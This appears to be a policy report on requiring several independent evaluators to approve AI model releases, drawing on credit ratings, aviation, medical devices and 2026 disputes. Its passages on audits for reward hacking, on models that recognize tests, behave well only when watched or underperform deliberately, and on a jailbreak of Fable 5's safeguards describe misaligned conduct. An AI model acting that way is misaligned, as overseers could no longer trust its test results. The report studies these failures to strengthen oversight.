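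If AI evaluators err independently at the rates used earlier, a 2-of-2 rule clears 4 percent of dangerous models. Letting the developer call in a third evaluator after a split raises this to 10.4 percent, or to 16.8 percent if the third evaluator misses 40 percent of dangerous models. The developer decides whether to have a third evaluator and who it will be, whereas in breast screening the programme calls in the third reader.

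*Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2012) examined why American companies bought a third credit rating for their bonds. Nearly all large bond issues already had ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), and Fitch usually supplied the third. Companies were more likely to get a Fitch rating when one of the other two agencies rated the bonds investment grade and the other rated them below it. About a quarter of the added Fitch ratings improved the bonds' rating for regulatory purposes.

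When Fitch broke a tie, investors accepted yields about 0.4 percentage points lower on bonds it placed above the line than on bonds it placed below, a large saving for the borrower. Away from the line, adding a Fitch rating had no clear effect on yields. Bongaerts and colleagues also tested how well the ratings predicted default over the next year. Moody's and S&P's ratings improved on predictions based on Fitch's alone, but adding Fitch's to theirs did not help significantly.

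They conclude that companies bought the third rating mainly to satisfy rules based on ratings. They also found some signs of shopping, since Fitch was more generous than usual when its rating could break a tie. Fitch may still have been right about those bonds, but its ratings determined whether many of them counted as investment grade while adding little information about whether they would default. Fixing the panel of evaluators in advance would prevent companies from adding one to break a tie.

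### More agencies and worse ratings

Fitch's growth also affected Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation to examine whether competition had improved the ratings from Moody's and S&P, as many policymakers expected.

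Competition from Fitch apparently made the ratings of the two older agencies, S&P and Moody's, worse. Where Fitch had a larger share of the market, they gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to the yields investors demanded. S&P's ratings also predicted default less well. In one analysis, where Fitch's share was low, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

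Fitch might have expanded in industries where defaults were already hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn tested for this and found that accounting data predicted defaults no worse in industries where Fitch was strong. They also predicted Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share, to avoid the influence of recent events in each industry. These checks make competition a plausible cause, though the study could not randomly assign Fitch to industries.

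One proposed explanation is that an agency expecting large future profits has good reason to protect its reputation, and a new rival weakens that reason by reducing those profits. Defaults are also rare and often happen years after the rating, so careless work takes a long time to show. Commercial AI evaluators could face the same pressure on profits and the same delay in exposing careless work. Licensing many evaluators and letting developers choose among them might therefore lower standards even at the good ones.

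A 2013 European Union regulation requires an issuer that seeks a credit rating for a structured finance product (a security built from a pool of loans or similar assets) to hire at least two agencies. The agencies must rate the product independently and may not have close ownership or management ties to each other. But they do not have to agree, and the issuer still chooses and pays them. Issuers must also consider, but need not hire, an agency with no more than 10 percent of the market.

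The European rule requiring a second rating provides another analysis, but it would have done little by itself to prevent the ratings failures before the 2008 financial crisis. Many of the mortgage securities that collapsed already had top ratings from both Moody's and S&P. Both agencies' models had underestimated how many American borrowers could default at once if house prices fell across the country, so the second rating repeated the error in the first. It is hard to measure how much the European rule has improved ratings, because the EU changed many other rules on these products after the crisis.

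### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner needs approval from the aviation authority of each country where an airline registers it. Boeing therefore needed many approvals to sell its 737 MAX worldwide, but a refusal by one authority would have blocked sales only in that authority's market. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first version in March 2017. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it the same month, and Transport Canada followed in June.

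These approvals were far from independent. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, a long-standing practice in American aviation. Under agreements meant to avoid duplicated work, the European and Canadian authorities examined selected features and relied largely on the FAA's findings for the rest. All three missed the danger of MCAS, a flight-control function that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor gave a false reading.

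A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, the flight-control software MCAS had acted on false sensor readings. Later in 2019, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without making sure that all the relevant FAA staff understood the change. Another authority that read the same incomplete documents would probably have missed the danger too.

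The authorities acted more independently after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and Europe on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. EASA and Transport Canada then did their own reviews before letting it fly again. EASA examined MCAS, the rest of the flight-control system and how pilots would respond to its failures. Both authorities had their own pilots fly the modified aircraft.

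The FAA, Transport Canada and EASA all accepted Boeing's main repair to the 737 MAX, new software that compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA cleared the aircraft to return to service on 18 November 2020, Transport Canada on 20 January 2021 and EASA on 27 January, ten weeks after the FAA.

Europe and Canada added their own conditions. A faulty sensor could also set off the stick shaker, which loudly vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and keep it going while the pilots tried to deal with the fault. Both authorities allowed pilots to stop a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA's procedures did not. Canada also set its own training requirements. EASA temporarily barred airlines from using the autopilot on certain high-precision landing approaches, and Boeing agreed to develop another source of data to check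 the two sensors against. In December 2022, the US Congress required Boeing to add such a source, and a way to silence false stall warnings, across the MAX fleet on a timetable linked to certification of the MAX 10.

The separate reviews identified improvements that the first authority had not required and that American lawmakers later adopted. But this is only one case, and nobody can tell whether those improvements have prevented an accident. The authorities were also investigating a known fault after two disasters, under worldwide scrutiny. Evaluators have a harder job when they test a new AI model without knowing where the danger lies.

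More design reviews could not catch every fault. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. The authorities had reviewed the aircraft's design, but the fault was in how Boeing built that particular aircraft.

### European medical devices

A company that wants to sell a pacemaker or an artificial hip in the European Union needs a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national government has authorized to assess medical devices. Many notified bodies are commercial companies, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the one that assesses its device. A certificate from any one of them is enough to sell the device throughout the EU, which amounts to a 1-of-n rule.

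In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant modelled on one that its maker had withdrawn as unsafe. They approached several notified bodies and found at least one that was ready to approve the design. The investigation showed that an unsafe design could be approved, but not how often real manufacturers look for a lenient body this way.

The scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, had a different cause. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Around 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The German company TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never tested the implants or examined the business records, which could have shown what silicone PIP was buying. French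 inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

PIP hid the fraud from its notified body, so a second body that also announced its visits would probably have missed it too. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong. The main remedy for this kind of fraud is a different kind of check, such as the unannounced visits and tests of product samples that the European Commission recommended in 2013. A regulation that took effect in 2021 made unannounced visits compulsory at least once every five years.

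The new regulation also restricts shopping around for a notified body. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and when it applies to a new one, it must disclose any earlier refusal and any application it withdrew before a decision. The manufacturer can still choose a lenient body first, but it can no longer legally hide an unsuccessful attempt from the next one. This rule would be fairly easy to copy for AI evaluators, even if they were not required to agree.

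For some high-risk devices, mainly certain implants, the notified body must also send its assessment of the clinical evidence to a panel of independent experts. The panel has 21 days to decide whether to give an opinion. It considers whether the device is novel and could have a major effect on patients, and whether there are signs that the risks of that type of device have grown. If the panel decides to give an opinion, it must do so within 60 days of receiving the documents. The experts read the notified body's report and the manufacturer's clinical evidence, but they do not run trials or test the device.

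A notified body must consider the panel's opinion and justify any decision not to follow it, but it does not need the panel's agreement. It may respond to the opinion by narrowing the approved use or requiring a follow-up study. If the panel misses its deadline, the notified body can proceed without an opinion. Under the same rule for AI, a model could be released without the second evaluator's opinion if that evaluator ran out of time.

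In its early years, the procedure appears to have produced opinions on only a minority of the devices that reached the panels. That may be sensible, since much of the benefit of a second review probably comes from reviewing the most novel devices. It is harder to tell how often an opinion has changed a decision, because the panel gives its opinion before the notified body finishes its assessment. The regulation requires the Commission to list the cases in which a notified body did not follow the panel's advice, but it is impossible to tell from such a list how many devices would have received a broader certificate without the panel, or whether the panel made patients safer.

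## How often AI evaluators disagree about the same model or output

Drug agencies and aviation authorities have judged the same products for decades, but AI evaluators have a much shorter shared record. Most of that record concerns smaller questions than whether to release a model, such as whether an AI agent handled a customer's request correctly. No published study appears to have had several bodies independently test the same frontier model and each say whether the developer should release it. But researchers have measured how often evaluators disagree on the smaller questions, and how often they are wrong on the same cases.

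### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two evaluators give the same verdict. It can be high just because both evaluators clear nearly everything. Suppose two evaluators judge 100 outputs from a mostly safe model, then another 100 outputs of which about half look dangerous. In each set, each evaluator flags eight outputs that the other clears, so they disagree on 16 and raw agreement is 84% both times.

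| Outputs | Both clear | Disagree | Both object | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe | 82 | 16 | 2 | 84% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Mixed | 42 | 16 | 42 | 84% | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the mostly safe set, each evaluator clears 90 outputs and objects to 10. Two evaluators who did that at random would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. In the mixed set, chance agreement is only 50 percent, so the same 84 percent raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.68.

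A release gate depends on evaluators' objections. When one evaluator objects to an output, the other also objects 20 percent of the time in the mostly safe set and 84 percent of the time in the mixed set.

Krippendorff's alpha compares how often evaluators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance. The 200 verdicts on the mostly safe set include 180 clearances and 20 objections, so two verdicts drawn at random would differ 18.1 percent of the time. The evaluators differed 16 percent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.16/0.181, or 0.12. Unlike basic kappa, alpha also works with more than two evaluators, with missing verdicts, and with scores on a scale, where it can give large differences more weight than small ones.

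These measures show how often evaluators agree, not whether they are right. Two evaluators who relied on the same faulty test could agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still clear dangerous models.

### Different tasks and different effort

Evaluators can reach different verdicts on the same model because they set it different tasks, put different amounts of effort or skill into drawing out its behaviour (elicitation), score the same output differently, or accept different levels of risk.

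The choice of tasks alone can make a model look dangerous or harmless. In 2025, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of puzzle set affected success more than any other setting. With a budget of about 150,000 tokens (fragments of text), one model succeeded in more than half of its attempts at the easier set and about 5 percent of its attempts at the harder one. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the model's tools made no significant difference.

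Results also depended on chance. Each model tried every puzzle ten times. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model solved 39 inconsistently. Two evaluators who used identical methods but tried each puzzle only once could therefore have reported quite different lists of the puzzles a model could solve.

Elicitation can matter even more. Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a situation meant to tempt the model under test, and other AI models score what happens. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, which here meant a coding agent making a project's checks pass without doing the work. They varied the auditor and the material it received. The table gives Grok 4.5's average reward-hacking score on a scale from 1 to 10.

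| Auditor | No extra material | A real codebase | A related test's description and past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Each figure is the average of 20 audits, and the same three AI judges scored every audit. Two evaluators could therefore have tested the same model for the same fault with the same tool and reported 1.3 and 9.1. Most of the increase in the last column came from the short description of the related test, which probably gave the auditor better ideas. The increase disappeared when the researchers used another group's wording of the task, so no single setup gives the true rate. A low score may only mean that the auditor did not think of the right temptation.

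In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Using another company's tests is useful for finding faults in a model. But because the two companies used different tests, a harsher result from one could as easily be due to the test as to the model. Neither company was deciding whether the other should release anything.

### Different scores for the same output

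Evaluators who look at exactly the same behaviour can still score it differently. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded 2,160 episodes in which AI agents served simulated airline and shop customers, and applied four automatic evaluators to each one:

- Native scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with the correct answer.
- An AI judge read the conversation and the agent's actions.
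- The same AI judge also received the company's policy.
- A simple rule, with no AI in it, checked whether the agent had changed the database when, and only when, the task called for a change.

When the AI judge scored an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time, but it agreed with native scoring only 56.2 percent of the time. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the episodes that native scoring passed. These counts give a kappa of about 0.07, barely better than chance. A developer who checked only the judge's consistency would have missed this disagreement.

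People also labelled 120 of the episodes. In 11, the agent had made a change it should not have, such as cancelling a reservation against the airline's policy. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it had the policy. The strongest AI judge in the study passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. The simple rule caught all 11 too, but the way Im counted cases largely guaranteed this. A case counted only if the agent had made a change the task did not call for, which is what the rule checks.

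The human labels were not a fully reliable standard either. Im and a colleague agreed on whether the agent had completed the task correctly in 84 percent of episodes, with a kappa of 0.69, close to that of the mixed set in the worked example. They agreed on whether it had followed the policy in 74 percent of episodes, with a kappa of only 0.31, even though they had the same policy in front of them and had met to align their criteria.

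Seah and colleagues compared AI judges with human annotators in nine languages, on tasks where an agent might commit fraud or leak private information. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The judges were usually more lenient. For example, when some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed them for going part of the way, but some judges passed them because the harm was incomplete. Annotators also argued about the tasks themselves, including whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

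The judges in Slater and colleagues' audits agreed fairly well on behaviour, with an alpha between 0.63 and 0.75, but alpha was never above 0.15 for how realistic the test scenarios were. Slater and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the realism scores, most of which were high. As with the mostly safe outputs in the worked example, the scores varied too little for alpha to be high. The low alpha therefore does not show either that the judges had very different ideas of realism or that they could recognize it.

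### Different thresholds

Two evaluators can accept the same evidence and still disagree about how much risk to allow. SecureBio's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra far outscored human experts on a virology test could lead one evaluator to demand stronger safeguards and another to object to any release.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the final message in 50 medical conversations and asked four AI models to reply. A safe reply would recognize that information was missing. Two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50 replies by the same written criterion and agreed on 37 (kappa = 0.47). One approved 26 replies and the other 35, and the same clinician was more lenient in 11 of the 13 disagreements. That looks more like a difference in strictness than random mistakes.

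Four AI judges scored the same replies, so voting rules can be compared. In the table, a false clearance is a reply that the AI panel approved and the clinician rejected, and a false hold is the reverse.

| AI judges who must approve | False clearances, stricter clinician | False holds, stricter clinician | False clearances, more lenient clinician | False holds, more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
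| At least 2 of 4 | 16 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| At least 3 of 4 | 12 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| All 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

If the stricter clinician is right, requiring unanimity halves the false clearances and adds two false holds. If the more lenient clinician is right, requiring unanimity prevents four false clearances and adds six false holds. The best value of k therefore depends partly on whose judgement counts as correct, which adding more AI judges cannot settle.

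Unanimity did not make the panel reliable by either standard. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four judges approved. On its own, one judge, Grok 4.3, matched the stricter clinician about as well as the unanimous panel did. All these comparisons are uncertain because they use only 50 replies. Some of the shortened messages still contained enough information to answer, so badly constructed tests may explain part of the disagreement.

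Studies of whether AI helps people make biological weapons have led to similar disputes. In an OpenAI study published in January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat. Some could use GPT-4 and the internet, while others could use only the internet. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it. OpenAI called the effect mild at most and, after correcting for the number of comparisons it had made, not statistically significant. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, thought the correction was too strict and the result more worrying. Evaluators could have the same argument over any borderline result unless they choose the statistical test and the threshold before they see the data.

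### AI judges that share their mistakes

Testing now produces more transcripts than human experts can read, so evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade the results. If three evaluators use the same model, their grades are not independent. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that the votes of nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. The judges, from seven model families, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent.

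All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and on 29 of those (9.1 percent) they were all wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02 percent of unanimous answers would have been wrong. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes even on pairs where at least 80 percent of the human annotators agreed, and to only 2.0 on a separate task with definite answers. Simulated panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

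Using judges from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. The errors of two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44, while those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining mistakes overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases with known results. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges worth about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time, whereas three independent judges with the same accuracy would have reached about 98 percent. The correlation was no lower after adjusting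 for how hard weaker models found each case.

The weaker judges made quite different mistakes from the frontier judges, and the errors of a frontier judge and a weaker one had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three best judges alone were still more accurate. In a simple majority vote, adding judges who make different mistakes helps, but it doesn't make up for much lower accuracy.

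Overlapping errors can also make a test result look more certain than it is. When Hossain and colleagues counted each of ten judges' votes as separate evidence, up to 28 percent of comparisons between two systems showed a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each case only once. An evaluator should therefore report how many different cases support its verdict, because many AI votes can come from only a few cases.

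An AI judge may also favour models from its own company. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 rated 14 percent of its own replies unsafe, while judges from the three other companies rated an average of 30 percent of them unsafe. GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model, which explains about 5 points of that 16-point gap. The remaining 11 points or so reflect extra leniency towards its own replies, though this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on 50 replies. An outside evaluator could easily avoid the problem by using a judge from a different company than the model's developer.

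Developers' safeguards can also affect several evaluators at once. Slater and colleagues replaced their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused to score so many transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to run some of the audits. Unlike a shared blind spot, such refusals are visible, but they could leave several evaluators without results on the same danger.

### What government institutes have tested together

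The US and British institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, according to UK AISI (2026). The network has published three joint testing exercises, all of which aimed to improve methods, not to determine whether a developer should release a model.

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same three benchmarks. Their staff coordinated in weekly meetings, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The benchmarks covered general abilities such as school mathematics, and the institutes acknowledged that some were probably too easy to distinguish good models. They documented their settings so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. In early 2025, another exercise tested models in several languages. Reviewers working in the same language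 found room for interpretation even with detailed guides, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

The third exercise produced the results on hacking, fraud and leaks described above. Nine institutes took part, but in the work on fraud and leaks, Singapore ran the main tests while the others mostly translated tasks and scored the outputs. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced each member's role in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system. Published reports may leave out some of what the other members did, but a report that lists many institutes can still be based largely on one set of test runs.

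Three institutes ran tests themselves in the hacking work, but they all used the version of the harder puzzle set that CAISI had written, so a fault in that code could have misled all three. Shared code and regular meetings help institutes learn from one another, but they also remove some of the disagreement that independent evaluators would have.

In 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested two models before their release, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute used some methods of its own, so their results provide some added coverage and some second opinions, but they don't show how often two institutes would disagree about a release.

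To count how often evaluators disagree, someone would have to give several of them the same version of a model and the same written question, and collect their verdicts before they talked to each other.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluators who use different tasks, tools and judges can still all fail if the model realizes they are testing it and changes its behaviour. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In the 2025 fraud tests, at least seven English transcripts contained signs of it. One agent, told to create a fake identity and apply for an American social security number, did so and added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

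That agent's awareness of being tested may have made it look worse, because it might have refused a request it believed was real. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test is a bigger problem for a release gate. While testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognizing the test. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by answering badly on purpose.

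If a dangerous model recognizes all three evaluators' tests and behaves well in each, all three will agree to clear it. This is a common-cause failure, so adding another evaluator helps only if the model fails to recognize that evaluator's tests.

More realistic tests might achieve that. In the joint exercise, a simulated version of the code-sharing site GitHub did not accept ordinary search commands, which could have revealed that it was a test. Seah and colleagues recommend copying the formats of real platforms. In Slater and colleagues' audits, giving the auditor a real codebase made some scenarios more realistic, but the tested models then cheated less. Models that behave well only in obvious tests would be expected to cheat more. The codebase may have limited the scenarios the auditor came up with, or the models may have taken realistic work more seriously. The judges rarely saw signs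 that a model had recognized the test, but a model can recognize a test without showing it in the transcript.

A panel could reduce this shared weakness by including an evaluator that does not depend on staged tests. That evaluator could examine records of the developer's staff using the model, or study the model's internal activity. METR uses evidence of this kind in its search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, although a model may also recognize that its training tasks are artificial.

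## Release decisions in 2026 where evaluators or officials disagreed

No panel of evaluators has yet voted on the release of a frontier model, so the closest evidence comes from disputes in 2026 between developers, officials and outside evaluators. The most public dispute concerned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the US government restricted three days after its release.

### The suspension of Fable 5

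On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, several private organizations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. Rostoum, writing for the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, says the US government had "reviewed and cleared" the model. Anthropic claimed only that officials had tested it, and the executive order of 2 June asked developers to share models voluntarily but did not ask them to wait for approval.

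Amazon researchers then found a way around part of the safeguards. Their method got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

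The two sides gave conflicting accounts of the hours before the order. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. Another official told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate before it turned to the controls, a remark Bracy quotes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. But a person close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call had included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

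The White House may also have had another motive for the controls. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. Most of these claims come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, so it is hard to know who is right about the phone calls.

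The severity of the weakness is easier to check. Officials told Fox Business that the weakness opened up the full hacking abilities of the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists also wrote to the government that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". This evidence favours Anthropic, but the company ran the comparison itself while trying to get its product back on the market. Another evaluator with Amazon's report could probably have repeated the comparison within days.

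Even if both sides had accepted that comparison, they might still have disagreed about how much weakness to tolerate. Anthropic expects some jailbreaks. Its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests, deliberately block many harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so that a minor jailbreak unlocks only something harmless. The government acted on a single reported jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying that standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

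Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said the government had lifted the controls, while S&P Global (2026) called the change a partial reversal. Anthropic was still working with the government on when its foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

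### Who decided that Fable 5 was too dangerous

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. Commerce had sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on these letters.

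Members of Congress asked whether Kessler's bureau had analysed the risk itself. He replied that this was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. The same department was thus responsible for assessing and restricting the model. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

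It is unclear what CAISI thought of Fable 5 on 12 June, because it published no verdict. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers already held that view when Commerce sent the letter, the government's evaluator disagreed with the officials who acted in its name.

### What a panel might have done

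Suppose CAISI, UK AISI and a private evaluator had formed a panel to decide on Fable 5 before its release. Their votes can only be guessed, and would have depended heavily on the question they were asked.

If the panel had been asked whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, all three evaluators would probably have cleared Fable 5, because none of the testers had found one. The model would then have been released on 9 June under either a 2-of-3 or a 3-of-3 rule, with the weakness that Amazon found. All three would probably have objected if the question had been whether any jailbreak existed, and either rule would then have blocked Fable 5 and presumably every other frontier model.

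The choice of k would have mattered if only one evaluator had been alarmed. Suppose CAISI had found Amazon's technique before launch and objected, while the other two evaluators thought it exposed nothing new. Anthropic could have released the model anyway under a 2-of-3 rule, but under 3-of-3 it would have had to satisfy CAISI first, perhaps by training the new classifier, which took less than three weeks. A short delay before launch would have been much less disruptive than withdrawing a model people were already using.

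A panel could also have voted on whether to withdraw the model. Under a 3-of-3 rule, CAISI's objection alone would have been enough to shut it down. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a second evaluator would also have had to object, which looks unlikely because many weaker models could do the same things. But Commerce used its export control powers, and a panel's approval would not have stopped the department unless the law limited those powers.

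Amazon's researchers found the weakness, but Amazon would not have had a vote on this panel, so a panel needs a way to consider findings from outsiders. CEPA points out that Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, which is a good reason not to give it a vote. Amazon's motives would matter less if the panel could reproduce its findings.

Anthropic has since started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale would rate how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. It would help evaluators answer the same question, but they would still have to agree on what score is too high. The companies are currently writing the scale themselves.

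### Mythos 5.1 and the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI had been testing Anthropic's models for some time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described an ongoing voluntary partnership in which both institutes had access to the company's systems at various stages of development. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised earlier and wider access to the US government but not to Britain.

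On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test the model first, although comparable American organizations had access. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute. The British government said that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

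Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. In its launch announcement, it said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to some American organizations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access. A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems first "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

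The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, so it may well have applied to Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic declined to comment, and the request may not have come before the launch. If it did, Anthropic would have found it hard to refuse. Kessler had said in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if the companies did not follow the voluntary process.

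The White House soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but cautioned that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (interview in Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). UK AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

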